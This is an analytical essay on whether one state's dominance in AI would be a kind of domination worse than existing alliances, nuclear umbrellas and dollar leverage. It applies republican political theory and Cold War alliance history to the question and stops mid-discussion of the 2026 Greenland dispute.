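# Does the existing international order already involve tolerable domination? An argument about AI hegemony

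## The argument and the terms it uses

Britain depends on the United States for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American companies develop the leading models, most of the computing power behind them is in American data centres, and the US government has legal authority over both. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would happen if Washington ordered those companies to stop serving Britain. It examines the case from the perspective of "middle powers", states such as Britain and Japan that have influence but cannot rival a superpower. It argues that their only credible threat is to side with China, and that a middle power without that option would be a "supplicant".

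One state might gain such a lead in AI that no other state could match or offset it. "AI hegemony" means lasting predominance of this kind, whether or not other states consent. One objection is that every other state would live at the leading state's mercy, even if that state meant well. A natural reply is that most states already live at somebody's mercy. Some rely on a nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear state's promise to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. Nearly all use a financial system built around the dollar, which gives the United States leverage over them. Any of five great powers can veto a UN Security Council resolution. On this view, if people can tolerate all this, they have no good reason to object to AI hegemony, which would be more of the same.

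The question is practical because AI capability is already so concentrated. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concluded in September 2026 that no middle power can match either country across the whole range of AI technology. American policy is to maintain this concentration. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to have allies build on American technology, according to Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack*. AI also does a growing share of the work of making AI, which may help a leader pull further ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming behind the products of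 Anthropic, a leading American developer, at 90 percent in January. Lawfare reports that many governments are hedging against the chance that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. But the American lead has limits, because even the superpowers depend on a supply chain that runs through the Dutch firm ASML, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, as the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) points out.

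### Domination and non-domination

The objection comes from republican theory, a school of political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Its leading figures are Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. On their view, one agent dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's important choices more or less at will, whether or not it uses that power. Freedom is non-domination, which means that no one has such power over you. The usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out, is a kindly slave-owner. The law lets him whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, his slaves would be freer than those of a cruel master, and a slave who learned to please him would become freer. Republicans find this absurd. They think the slaves are unfree because the master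 has standing power over them, however kindly he is. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) repeats that the slave lacks freedom however much latitude the master allows, and adds that in contemporary versions of the theory any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom.

Republicans have long said the same of whole peoples. Suppose colonists win independence from an empire that governed them with something like benign neglect, and their new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. They now face more interference than before, yet few people would say that independence has made them less free. In 1769 Joseph Priestley wrote of the lightly taxed American colonies that the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than to improve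 his character.

Good intentions therefore do not answer the objection to AI hegemony. A state that promised to leave others alone, and kept the promise for fifty years, would still be like the kindly slave-owner if only its own will held it to the promise. Philosophers already debate a similar case in which an AI system is the master and all of humanity are the slaves. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate us, since the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Neither paper is about relations between states, but the same disagreement arises over a benevolent hegemon.

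### The reply in four premises

Set out in full, the reply needs four premises:

1. Most states are already subject to the unchecked power of others, that is, to power which no rule, institution or other party can reliably stop or call to account.
2. This condition is tolerable.
3. AI hegemony would differ from it only in degree.
4. Whoever tolerates a condition has no principled objection to more of it.

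It follows that people who tolerate the present order cannot consistently object to AI hegemony on the ground that it would be domination. The argument does not apply to anyone who does not tolerate that order, and it does not show that AI hegemony would be good. The race to achieve it might start a war or end with humans losing control of the technology, and the four premises address neither danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) includes both among the dangers it describes.

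This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it are easy to find in print, but no author seems to have stated all four premises together.

A critic can deny any of the premises, but each denial brings further commitments. For example, a critic may deny that most states live under unchecked power, on the grounds that an ally of the United States can leave the alliance, look for other partners or impose consequences for American pressure, and that inequality with such checks is not domination. The critic can then accept the present order and still oppose AI hegemony. But this position requires the checks to work in practice, for weak states as well as for rich allies. The critic would also have to withdraw the objection to AI hegemony if an AI hegemon faced equally effective checks.

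Someone may accept that the power is unchecked but deny that it is tolerable. This is the most consistent way to oppose AI hegemony and also the most demanding, because the same reasoning counts against the nuclear umbrella and the dollar's international role. Governments disagree about how much dependence to accept. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) observes that full alignment with one AI superpower is an unacceptable threat to sovereignty for some countries, while for others it brings security and domestic benefits. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, gets nationwide access to a chatbot through an OpenAI programme. A republican would not take such a bargain as proof that the dependence is harmless, since a state may accept a protector because its other options are worse.

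The claim that AI hegemony would differ in kind from existing domination is both a moral judgement and a forecast that a large enough lead in AI would take away the means by which weaker states now resist stronger ones. *Will there be an AI hegemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "escape velocity" for the point at which the leader advances too fast for the others to organise counter-power in time. Would-be hegemons of the past tended to fail once their expansion slowed and threatened states had time to form coalitions. The post therefore expects a hegemon to be much less likely if the transition to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, takes ten years. An objection to AI hegemony based on a difference in kind thus depends partly on how fast AI advances.

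That leaves the principle that tolerating something rules out objecting to more of it. Stated this simply, it looks weak. People can tolerate some noise from their neighbours and object to a lot of it without being inconsistent. Republicans can say that domination is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an arrangement but can be outweighed. On this view, a little domination may be worth tolerating for the sake of peace even if a lot is not. But republicans who say this need to explain where the limit lies. Otherwise, a defender of AI hegemony can fairly suspect them of setting it just above the level of domination they are used to.

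### Who comes near the reply

People who argue for an American or democratic lead in AI do not usually discuss domination by the side they favour. But they suggest that the world already rests on one side's superior power, that this has gone well, and that AI should continue it. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* identifies this outlook with the hope that AI will extend American hegemony, and "extend" suggests that the new hegemony would differ from the existing one in degree.

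The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the case most bluntly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes, "We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence," which comes close to affirming the first two premises. His plan for superintelligence has a precedent in the present order. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime that American military power ultimately underwrote. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win the race to superintelligence, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs in exchange for accepting nonproliferation and safety rules.

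Yet Aschenbrenner's own account of the technology is hard to reconcile with a mere difference of degree. He expects that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost 292 dead against Iraq's tens of thousands. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that it would probably allow the leader to destroy a rival's nuclear forces first. If he is right, China would have no means of enforcing the guarantee of noninterference. Aschenbrenner says that anyone would find it difficult to resist the temptation to use such power, but he hopes that America's constitutional tradition will restrain it. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful,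 objecting that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States and that the plan assumes a government that cares about safety. Both points matter to a weaker state because the reliability of the guarantee would depend on the government that gave it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a coalition to a single state. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and the benefits of AI as a carrot, sharing those benefits with a widening group of countries in exchange for their support, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. The hoped-for result is an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United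 States without a rival. The phrase makes AI hegemony sound like a longer version of a moment that many people remember fondly. For a state outside the coalition, the length is part of the problem, because American dominance after 1991 eventually ended.

A second essay, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is darker. He writes that it is hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military alone controlled what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he likens the contest to a war between humans and mice. He ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might abuse such power. His remedies for democracies mostly protect citizens from their own governments, for example by ruling out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, including some offensive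 uses of autonomous weapons, which would be a real restraint if it held. But he wants the democratic coalition to predominate, and he believes that only comparably powerful AI could defend against powerful AI, so states without it would have to trust the coalition to observe the taboo.

Both positions rest on an assumption that Mateusz (2025), in a LessWrong post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, calls the "beneficial US hegemony thesis". It holds that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing usually leave this thesis in the background and argue only about whether to race. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the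 term "dominance doctrine" for the prediction that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. This prediction is separate from the thesis, since a person can believe it and dread the outcome.

The closest thing to an open debate about whether AI hegemony would differ from earlier hegemony in degree or in kind took place in the comments on another LessWrong post, *Pause at least after unipolarity* (Matolcsi, 2026). David Matolcsi expects AI to lead, probably within a lifetime, to a world with one dominant military power or bloc. A commenter replied that the United States already held that position around 2000, when it had no serious rival and defined and policed the international system. Matolcsi answered that he meant something stronger and more stable, close to a worldwide monopoly on violence. He pointed out that China already had nuclear weapons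 in 2000, and that Russia might have used its own if the United States had attacked China.

The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in the newsletter *Nonzero*, challenges the assumption that American dominance would be good. Writing in February, he sets aside the dangers of the AI race and grants for the sake of argument that China's authoritarian system makes a Chinese lead distinctively worrying. He then asks why an American lead should not also be worrying, in a different way. He says the United States violated the UN Charter by attacking Iran from the air and invading Venezuela in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, and that its earlier violations include Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989, Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. China, he says, has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He also cites American economic pressure, such as the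 blockade that had brought Cuba close to collapse. Wright does not conclude that China would make the better hegemon. He wants the two countries to negotiate, with some form of international governance of AI as the long-term aim.

His comparison is better evidence about the present than about what China would do with hegemony, since for much of that period China had far less ability to use force far from its borders. A republican would not need the list, because a hegemon that had never abused its power would still hold it. But anyone who calls the existing order tolerable because the United States seldom uses its power against weaker states has to account for Panama, Iraq and Cuba.

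## When one state's power over another is domination

The invasions and blockades on Robert Wright's list are not the only means by which one state can control another.

Suppose a small state is deciding whether to let a foreign navy use one of its ports, and a much larger neighbour wants it to refuse. On Pettit's account, the neighbour controls the decision to the extent that it makes a refusal more likely. This control is harmless if the neighbour only sends an admiral to argue that the foreign navy will bring trouble, because the small state can consider the argument and reject it. Control is "alien", the word Pettit used in earlier papers on international relations, when the small state cannot simply say no to the neighbour and the neighbour's will replaces its own.

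Alien control can come about in three ways. The most visible is interference. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, mentions military intervention, economic sanctions and threats to keep a state out of important international agreements. A sanction can interfere by making an option worse without removing it. The small state can still open its port to the foreign navy, but it will lose the neighbour's trade if it does. Second, the neighbour can stand by, doing nothing if the small state refuses the navy but watching and ready to step in if it doesn't. Third, the small state's ministers may be so intimidated that they never put the question on the agenda. A historian who counted interventions would miss most control of the second and third kinds.

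To count as domination, the power must also be more or less unchecked and extend to choices that matter. At the extreme, as Pettit defines it, the powerful agent can interfere without difficulty, opposition or loss to itself. Pettit calls the choices that matter a people's "sovereign liberties", meaning the choices that every people could make at the same time without a master. They do not include attacking other peoples or exhausting shared fishing stocks, so a sanction that only deters a state from annexing its neighbour interferes with that state without invading its sovereign liberties. Pettit leaves the exact list to long international debate, so there will be hard cases, such as industrial subsidies that ruin a competitor abroad.

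### Whose freedom is at stake

A state has no life of its own to lead, and Pettit agrees that the domination of a corporate body is bad only because of what happens to its people. Citizens are free in relation to their own government only if they control it together. If an outside power can stop that government from adopting certain laws, the citizens no longer fully control it, and they are subject to the outsider's power through their own state. A treaty that the state has freely accepted is different, because its citizens have endorsed that constraint.

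For this reason, Pettit limits the complaint to representative states, meaning those fit to speak for their people. Democracies qualify, and so may some effective, non-oppressive governments that are not democratic. If a tyrant's government falls under foreign control, the people have not lost control of it, because they never had any. Pettit also fears that protecting every state could license "wholesale mayhem or murder" behind closed borders. He holds that every people, whatever its government, has a claim against outside domination, but that an oppressive or failed state has no such claim of its own.

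Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, argues that this limit does not follow even from Pettit's own premises. She says that dominating a group means dominating its members in what they can do only together. A citizen cannot choose alone to have a free national health service, just as a violinist cannot choose alone to perform Mahler's Fifth Symphony. People can lose such choices even when they are individually secure. The subjects of a dictatorship may have little say in what their state does, but they retain what Gädeke calls constitutive power, the ability to take over its institutions and make the state their own.

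Gädeke imagines a brutal dictatorship, A, beside a far stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to build a free state. They can build only what B will tolerate, which was already true under the dictator. B therefore dominated the people of A as well as their government. She makes the same point about lenders, such as the International Monetary Fund, that can demand political and economic reforms in return for urgently needed loans. Citizens may protest, but the lenders are not part of a system those citizens could ever take over.

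The other defence of Pettit's limit is that foreign domination may be justified if it frees people from worse domination at home. Gädeke replies that outside powers often strengthen the local elites who do the oppressing, and that weighing one kind of domination against another is very hard. Her deeper objection is that a strong state that decides for itself that its control is beneficial already has the unchecked power that needed justifying. A particular intervention may be legitimate when common institutions authorise and limit it, but that does not justify a standing power to interfere.

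Gädeke's argument about constitutive power seems right. It matters here because the objection to AI hegemony is supposed to hold on behalf of every state outside the leading one, including China, and on Pettit's narrower view many governments could not raise it in their own name. Her position is less helpful when a government is massacring its people and no common institution can act. Such cases are a reason to permit some interventions, but a permanent foreign master goes far beyond that.

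### Influence, bargaining, dependence and hierarchy

Powerful states affect weaker ones in many ways that are not domination. New Zealand gave its central bank an inflation target in 1990, and Canada and Britain adopted their own within three years. New Zealand influenced them by example and could have done nothing to them if they had ignored it.

In 2008 Norway promised Brazil up to a billion dollars for reducing deforestation in the Amazon. This was bargaining because it gave Brazil an extra option, which Brazil could refuse without being worse off than before. Bargaining comes closer to domination when the weaker side cannot realistically refuse, like Gädeke's borrowers, and closer still when the stronger side can create the need it then offers to meet.

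Dependence is also different from domination. Most of the Nile water that reaches Egypt falls as rain in the Ethiopian highlands. For most of history Egypt depended on the weather there, and no Ethiopian government could do much about the flow. Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because he thinks freedom requires that we not depend on another's will, not that we be self-sufficient. Ethiopia's great dam on the Blue Nile, which opened in 2025, changes the case because Ethiopia can now hold back water. Whether that amounts to domination depends on how much it can hold back, for how long, and what Egypt could do in response.

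Finally, hierarchy can exist under rules that bind the more powerful state. Population counts in most votes in the Council of the European Union, so Germany's vote weighs far more than Malta's. But Germany cannot use that weight to give Malta orders at will, because treaties fix the voting rules, a court enforces them, and Malta is free to leave.

### The problem of cheap domination

These distinctions all depend on who is able to interfere with whom, and almost everyone is able to interfere with someone. A strong man could knock down a weaker one, and whoever reaches the café first can take the last seat. If every such capacity counts as domination, then domination is a permanent part of living among other people, and it makes no sense to complain about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". It also reports Keith Dowding's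 version, the coalition problem, which is that whatever you want to do, some group of people could always stop you if they joined forces.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, develops the problem into an attack on the whole theory. He imagines a slave with three masters, none strong enough to overpower him alone, though any two could. One is eager to do so and the other two are kind. The slave is at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could change her mind and join the attack. Now suppose that all three are kind. Only one master's intentions have changed, and republicans insist that good intentions do not make anyone free. The slave still has good reason to keep all three masters happy, because any two could still overpower him.

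Simpson sets the case in rural India, where upper-caste villagers have lynched Dalits, the people once called untouchables, for drawing water from a shared well. In Simpson's version, everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, and a Dalit pumps water there without fear. The villagers could still gang up on him, and only their convictions stop them. Simpson argues that if a master's benevolence does not free a slave, the villagers' convictions cannot free the Dalit. By the same reasoning, nobody is free, not even presidents and generals, because other people could gang up on them too.

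Simpson anticipates that republicans might deny that an unorganised crowd has power, because it is not an agent. But republicans rely on such a crowd to control the state, since the people's ability to rise against a government is ultimately what keeps it in check. If the people have that ability without being organised, they must also be able to crush any one of their fellow citizens. In *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, Carter (2019) makes a similar objection to a related theory of freedom, arguing that if the mere possibility of constraint makes people unfree, however improbable the constraint, then unfreedom is everywhere.

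Niko Kolodny's version, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), targets two commitments that he thinks are untenable together. "Possibilism" is the view that you are dominated as soon as another will could encroach on you, however well disposed it is. "Will universality" is the view that any will can dominate, including a group's. You would plainly suffer encroachment if every other will, single or collective, turned against you, so on these views you can never escape domination. Kolodny thinks a better complaint is against inferiority to another person. But he restricts inferiority to relations between individual human beings, so a small state could not make this complaint about a large one.

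### A power that exists and a power that might

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept most of Simpson's steps. They agree that self-restraint is not enough, and that freedom would be impossible if every possible group had the power he describes, but they deny that every possible group has it. Their example is a woman who jogs through a city park each evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her. Even if two of them want to, they cannot do it together unless each knows that the other is willing and both can see a way to go about it, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society it is risky even to ask, because the other person may be horrified. Until the two solve these problems, they might become a threat to her, but they do not dominate her.

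The contrasting case is a Black customer who walks into a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Nobody there has made a plan, but they all know that if one of them orders the customer out, the rest will support that person. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team, and it dominates the customer even if everyone goes on quietly drinking coffee. They apply the same idea to popular control of government. Citizens are a capable team for protesting against a government that breaks the constitution if they can count on one another to join in, but that doesn't mean they can count on one another to persecute a random neighbour.

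Pettit uses the same idea in 2026 to answer Kolodny. He argues that if it is possible *for* an agent to interfere with you as things stand, that agent already dominates you, even if it never acts. If it is only possible *that* some agent will come to have such a power, there is just a chance of domination, which deserves worry in proportion to its likelihood. On Pettit's view, an agent must also know of its power in order to have it, although its victim need not know. Kolodny objects that people who could jointly overpower someone will probably find this out. Pettit grants the point, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

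This answer works, but it implies that if the slave's three masters have never discussed him and have no common plan, they may not yet dominate him together, even though they could agree on a plan in a minute and he has every reason to fear them. Lovett and Pettit accept this result and attribute his fear to the probability that a dominating team will form. Readers who think domination is wrong because it makes people live in fear may find this distinction too fine.

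It also protects states less well than it protects joggers. There are fewer than two hundred states, they keep embassies in one another's capitals, and a government can ask an ally about sanctions against a third country without causing a scandal. Many allies already have joint war plans and are used to acting together. A coalition of great powers is therefore much more likely to be a capable team than two strangers beside a park are.

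For AI, the distinction separates two complaints that are easily confused. One is that Washington can already cut Britain off from American models. The other is that a state might achieve AI hegemony. No state has it yet, so the case for preventing it has to rest on how likely it is and how bad it would be.

### What premise 1 can mean

The reply to the objection begins with the premise that most states already live under the unchecked power of others. This is easy to prove if domination is defined loosely. France could destroy Brasília with nuclear weapons, and the rest of the world could ruin the United States by refusing to trade with it. But if such facts are enough for domination, then all states are dominated, even the strongest, and the premise no longer distinguishes weak states from strong ones.

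The second premise is then easy to grant as well, because people do tolerate the bare possibility that the rest of the world might turn on them. The third is harder to grant, because AI hegemony would give one organised agent a power that it knew it had and could use when it liked, which is hardly just more of the same possibility. In the reply, "domination" would have a loose sense when applied to the present order and a strict sense when applied to AI hegemony. If the strict sense is used throughout, the third premise is more plausible, but the first then needs evidence about particular powers over particular states.

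A critic of the reply can make the opposite unfair move and define domination so strictly that nothing short of colonial rule would count. No state can interfere with another without any consequences for itself, and it nearly always meets some opposition. Pettit treats interference without such consequences as the extreme of domination, not its definition, so a state may still dominate another even when using its power has serious consequences for itself. Judging each case requires examining how far the state's power is really checked.

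### The five questions

The debate over cheap domination suggests what to look for. There must first be an agent, a state or a group of states ready to act together, that has the power now. Five questions can then be asked about that power:

1. *Which choices does it reach?* A power over a state's form of government, laws, alliances or trade touches its basic liberties. A power over where its delegation sits at a conference does not. This comes from Pettit's sovereign liberties, and it disposes of the café seat.
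2. *May its holder act at will?* Known and reliably enforced rules can take a decision out of the holder's hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Lovett once argued that such rules reduce domination even when the powerful write them for their own benefit. The difficulty is that laws enforcing racial segregation were also rules. It therefore matters who can change them.
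3. *What does acting cost the holder?* If using a power would damage its holder badly, the weaker state has some protection that does not rest on goodwill. The cost must fall on the holder whatever its mood, since a twinge of conscience is the kind of internal restraint that republicans discount.
4. *Can the weaker state exit?* In Lovett's early work, a worker who can easily find an equally good job is not dependent enough on an employer for domination. Kolodny, from the other camp, likewise thinks inequality less objectionable when people can readily escape it. For states the measure is the time and money that leaving would take.
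5. *What counter-power does it have?* Gädeke's guerrillas could overthrow their dictator but could do nothing about the neighbour. A state that can retaliate, or can count on others to help it, is in a better position even if it cannot leave.

B's power over A is the worst case on all five questions. It extends to A's form of government, no rule limits it, and B loses little by using it, while A can neither move away nor fight back. Few real relations between states are so clear, and the answers will often conflict. The five questions are this reference's own. They draw on Pettit, Lovett, Gädeke and their critics, none of whom proposes them as a single test.

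## Alliances and nuclear umbrellas

These questions are awkward to apply to alliances, because the weaker state has often asked for the arrangement. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, spent much of 1948 urging a hesitant US government to commit to defending Western Europe, and the North Atlantic Treaty followed in 1949. The United States now promises to defend more than thirty countries that have no nuclear weapons, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Few joined under duress, although Japan signed its first security treaty in 1951 while American forces still occupied it.

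### How a nuclear umbrella works

A state deters an attack by convincing potential attackers that they would lose more than they gained. In extended deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate on an ally's behalf, which is harder to believe. If the Soviet army had overrun West Germany, an American president would have had to choose between accepting an ally's defeat and starting a nuclear exchange that could destroy American cities. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, told John F. Kennedy that he doubted the United States would trade New York for Paris.

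A doubtful promise can still deter. Suppose the attacker would gain G if the protector stayed out and lose L if the protector fought, and puts the chance of a fight at p. The expected value of attacking is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative whenever p is greater than G/(G + L). If the attacker would lose nineteen times as much in a nuclear war as it hoped to gain, any chance above 5 percent should be enough to stop it. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, used the same figure in his rule of thumb that it took 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. This is one reason allies have wanted American soldiers on their soil. An invasion would kill some of them, and a president would then find it harder to stay out.

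Under a nuclear umbrella, the protector decides whether to fight. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" after an attack on another, so the United States chooses its own response. It stores nuclear bombs in several European countries, where some allied pilots train to drop them, but only the American president can authorize their release. West Germany also promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the allies without nuclear weapons later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids them to acquire any. An ally that stopped trusting American protection would need years to build a substitute and would be exposed in the meantime.

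Allies in this position have two opposite fears, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder analysed in the 1980s. They fear abandonment, in which the protector fails to defend them when they are attacked, and entrapment, in which it drags them into a war over something they do not care about. An ally that stays close to its protector for fear of abandonment will find it harder to keep out of the protector's wars. South Korea sent more than 300,000 soldiers to Vietnam over nine years, partly to keep American troops in Korea, but Richard Nixon still withdrew a division of about 20,000 from Korea in 1971. De Gaulle had reason to fear entrapment in October 1962, when Kennedy's envoy Dean Acheson came to Paris with news of the coming blockade of Cuba. De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult him or to inform him, and Acheson said to inform him. De Gaulle supported Kennedy, but he had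 no say in a crisis that could have brought nuclear war to France.

A state that merely declines to defend another does not obviously dominate it, since it takes nothing away from it. But once a state has disarmed in reliance on a promise of protection, its protector can control it by threatening to withdraw that promise. The ally's ministers may start to anticipate what the protector wants, even if they never hear the threat.

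### Lanoszka's test

Political scientists have often classified unequal relations between states by how much consent or coercion they involve. David Lake treats hierarchy as a bargain in which weaker states give up some autonomy in return for order. In 2013 Alexander Lanoszka argued that consent and coercion are poor criteria and proposed a test drawn from republican theory. In a hierarchy of domination, the stronger state can assert itself whenever it likes, and the weaker state cannot leave peacefully by its own decision. In a hierarchy without domination, the stronger state has something like a power of attorney. It may use coercion, but only to advance a goal both sides have agreed on, and the weaker state can end the contract by withdrawing or letting it expire. Lanoszka applied the test to the Cold War, treating Soviet relations with Central and Eastern Europe as domination and contrasting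 them with American relations with Western Europe.

France provides the best evidence for the American side of the comparison. In March 1966 de Gaulle told Lyndon Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated command, the structure through which an American general would direct allied troops in a war. He gave foreign forces in France until April 1967 to leave or accept French command. Washington protested that its base agreements did not allow such an abrupt cancellation, but Johnson ruled out retaliation. Tens of thousands of Americans left, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. France remained a party to the treaty, with the same claim to help under Article 5, and rejoined the command in 2009.

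On 1 November 1956, Imre Nagy's government announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and would be neutral. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the uprising, and the government that Moscow installed hanged Nagy in 1958. The Soviet leaders had decided to invade the day before the announcement, when Nagy had already promised to end one-party rule, so leaving the pact was only part of the reason for the invasion.

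Alexander Dubček's government in Czechoslovakia abolished censorship in 1968, but it did not try to leave the Warsaw Pact and assured Moscow that it would stay. That August the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded with hundreds of thousands of troops. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then declared that a threat to socialism in one country concerned all socialist countries, which left Moscow to decide what counted as a threat. Few cases show more clearly one state's power to control another's form of government at will.

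The contrast is real, but France was an unusually easy ally to lose. It had tested its own nuclear bomb in 1960, and West Germany lay between it and the Soviet army, so it kept much of NATO's protection after leaving the command. West Germany could not have done the same. A written right to leave is also weak evidence that members can use it. The Warsaw Treaty allowed members to leave after twenty years, but Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, days after it announced its withdrawal. The Soviet Union did let Albania leave in 1968, but Albania shared no border with any other member.

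The United States did not always keep to an agreed purpose either. Before the Italian election of 1948, a year before Italy joined NATO, the CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats, and Secretary of State George Marshall warned that a Communist victory would cost Italy its American aid. The threat to stop aid might count as hard bargaining, but the secret funding was interference on the republican definition because it misled voters about who was seeking their support. This interference was still much less severe than the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

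### South Korea and Taiwan

Two Asian governments tried to make weapons that would have reduced their need for a protector. Park Chung-hee, South Korea's authoritarian president, began secret work on a nuclear bomb in the early 1970s, as Nixon was withdrawing troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. India's nuclear test in 1974 led Washington to examine such purchases more closely. During 1975 American officials threatened to hold up loans and export licences for South Korea's nuclear power stations. In December the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that the wider partnership, including security cooperation, was at risk. Seoul cancelled the French plant in January 1976. In May Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear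 weapons. Park suspended the main project by the end of the year.

Taiwan's programme grew out of China's first nuclear test in 1964 and relied on a Canadian research reactor. After American protests in September 1976, Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to reprocess spent fuel. The following year the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan end the suspect work and threatened to stop the nuclear cooperation that supplied its power stations with fuel. In December 1978 Washington gave a year's notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, but it kept its power to restrain Taiwan's weapons work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor for good, and Taiwan did so that year.

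A defender of American policy can say that this was an example of Lanoszka's power of attorney. Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and South Korea in April 1975, so Washington was enforcing a rule that both had accepted. But South Korea joined under pressure, and Washington chose when to be strict. It tolerated Israel's arsenal, and for most of the 1980s it kept sending aid to Pakistan despite Pakistan's work on a bomb, because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Neither Israel nor Pakistan had signed the treaty, so the cases are not quite parallel, but they suggest that American interests mattered at least as much as the rule.

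It is also doubtful that building a nuclear bomb passes Pettit's test for a basic liberty of states, because a world in which every people had nuclear weapons might leave all of them less secure in their choices. If it fails the test, stopping Park's bomb did not by itself invade South Korea's freedom. The greater difficulty is that the United States, after closing off this substitute for its protection, remained free to reduce that protection. Jimmy Carter announced in 1977 that American ground combat forces would leave South Korea, although he later suspended the plan. Taiwan lost its treaty altogether. A protector that can block every alternative and also withdraw its own help has much more power than one that can only withdraw its help.

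### Leaving when leaving is ruinous

South Korea had a legal right to leave its alliance with the United States, since the 1953 treaty lets either side withdraw on a year's notice. But Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and no other power was offering to replace American protection. In 1748 David Hume mocked a similar argument, that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he could jump into the sea.

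North Korea, not the United States, makes leaving the alliance ruinous for South Korea. This matters for assigning blame, but it matters less for judging how much power the United States has, because South Korea has just as much reason to please Washington wherever the danger comes from. A republican asks what the protector could do and what the ally could do about it, and the answers are the same whether or not the protector created the ally's predicament.

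The right to leave is still valuable. The protector won't attack a state that uses it, and a state can wait to use it until its circumstances improve. In September 1991 the Senate of the Philippines, a poor country and former American colony, refused to renew the lease on the American naval base at Subic Bay, and the last American forces left in November 1992. After disputes with China at sea, the Philippines signed an agreement in 2014 that gave American forces access to its bases again. New Zealand barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports in the 1980s and lost its American guarantee, but nobody invaded it. Hungary had no comparable freedom until Soviet power was collapsing. Lanoszka's test covers only whether a state can leave peacefully, not whether it can bear the other consequences of leaving.

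### The Greenland dispute

In January 2026, even the assurance that the United States would not use force against an ally came into doubt. Donald Trump wanted Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory of 57,000 people. He refused to rule out taking it by military or economic force (Reuters, *Denmark Ratifies Trump Deal Over Greenland, Hoping to End Conflict*, 2026). He threatened tariffs on European allies until the United States controlled the island and suggested that he might leave NATO (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). Several European countries sent troops to Greenland to prepare for a possible American invasion (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *What Stands Out in the US-Greenland-Denmark Agreement*, 2026). The troops could not have won a battle there, but they could have made one very damaging politically for the United States.

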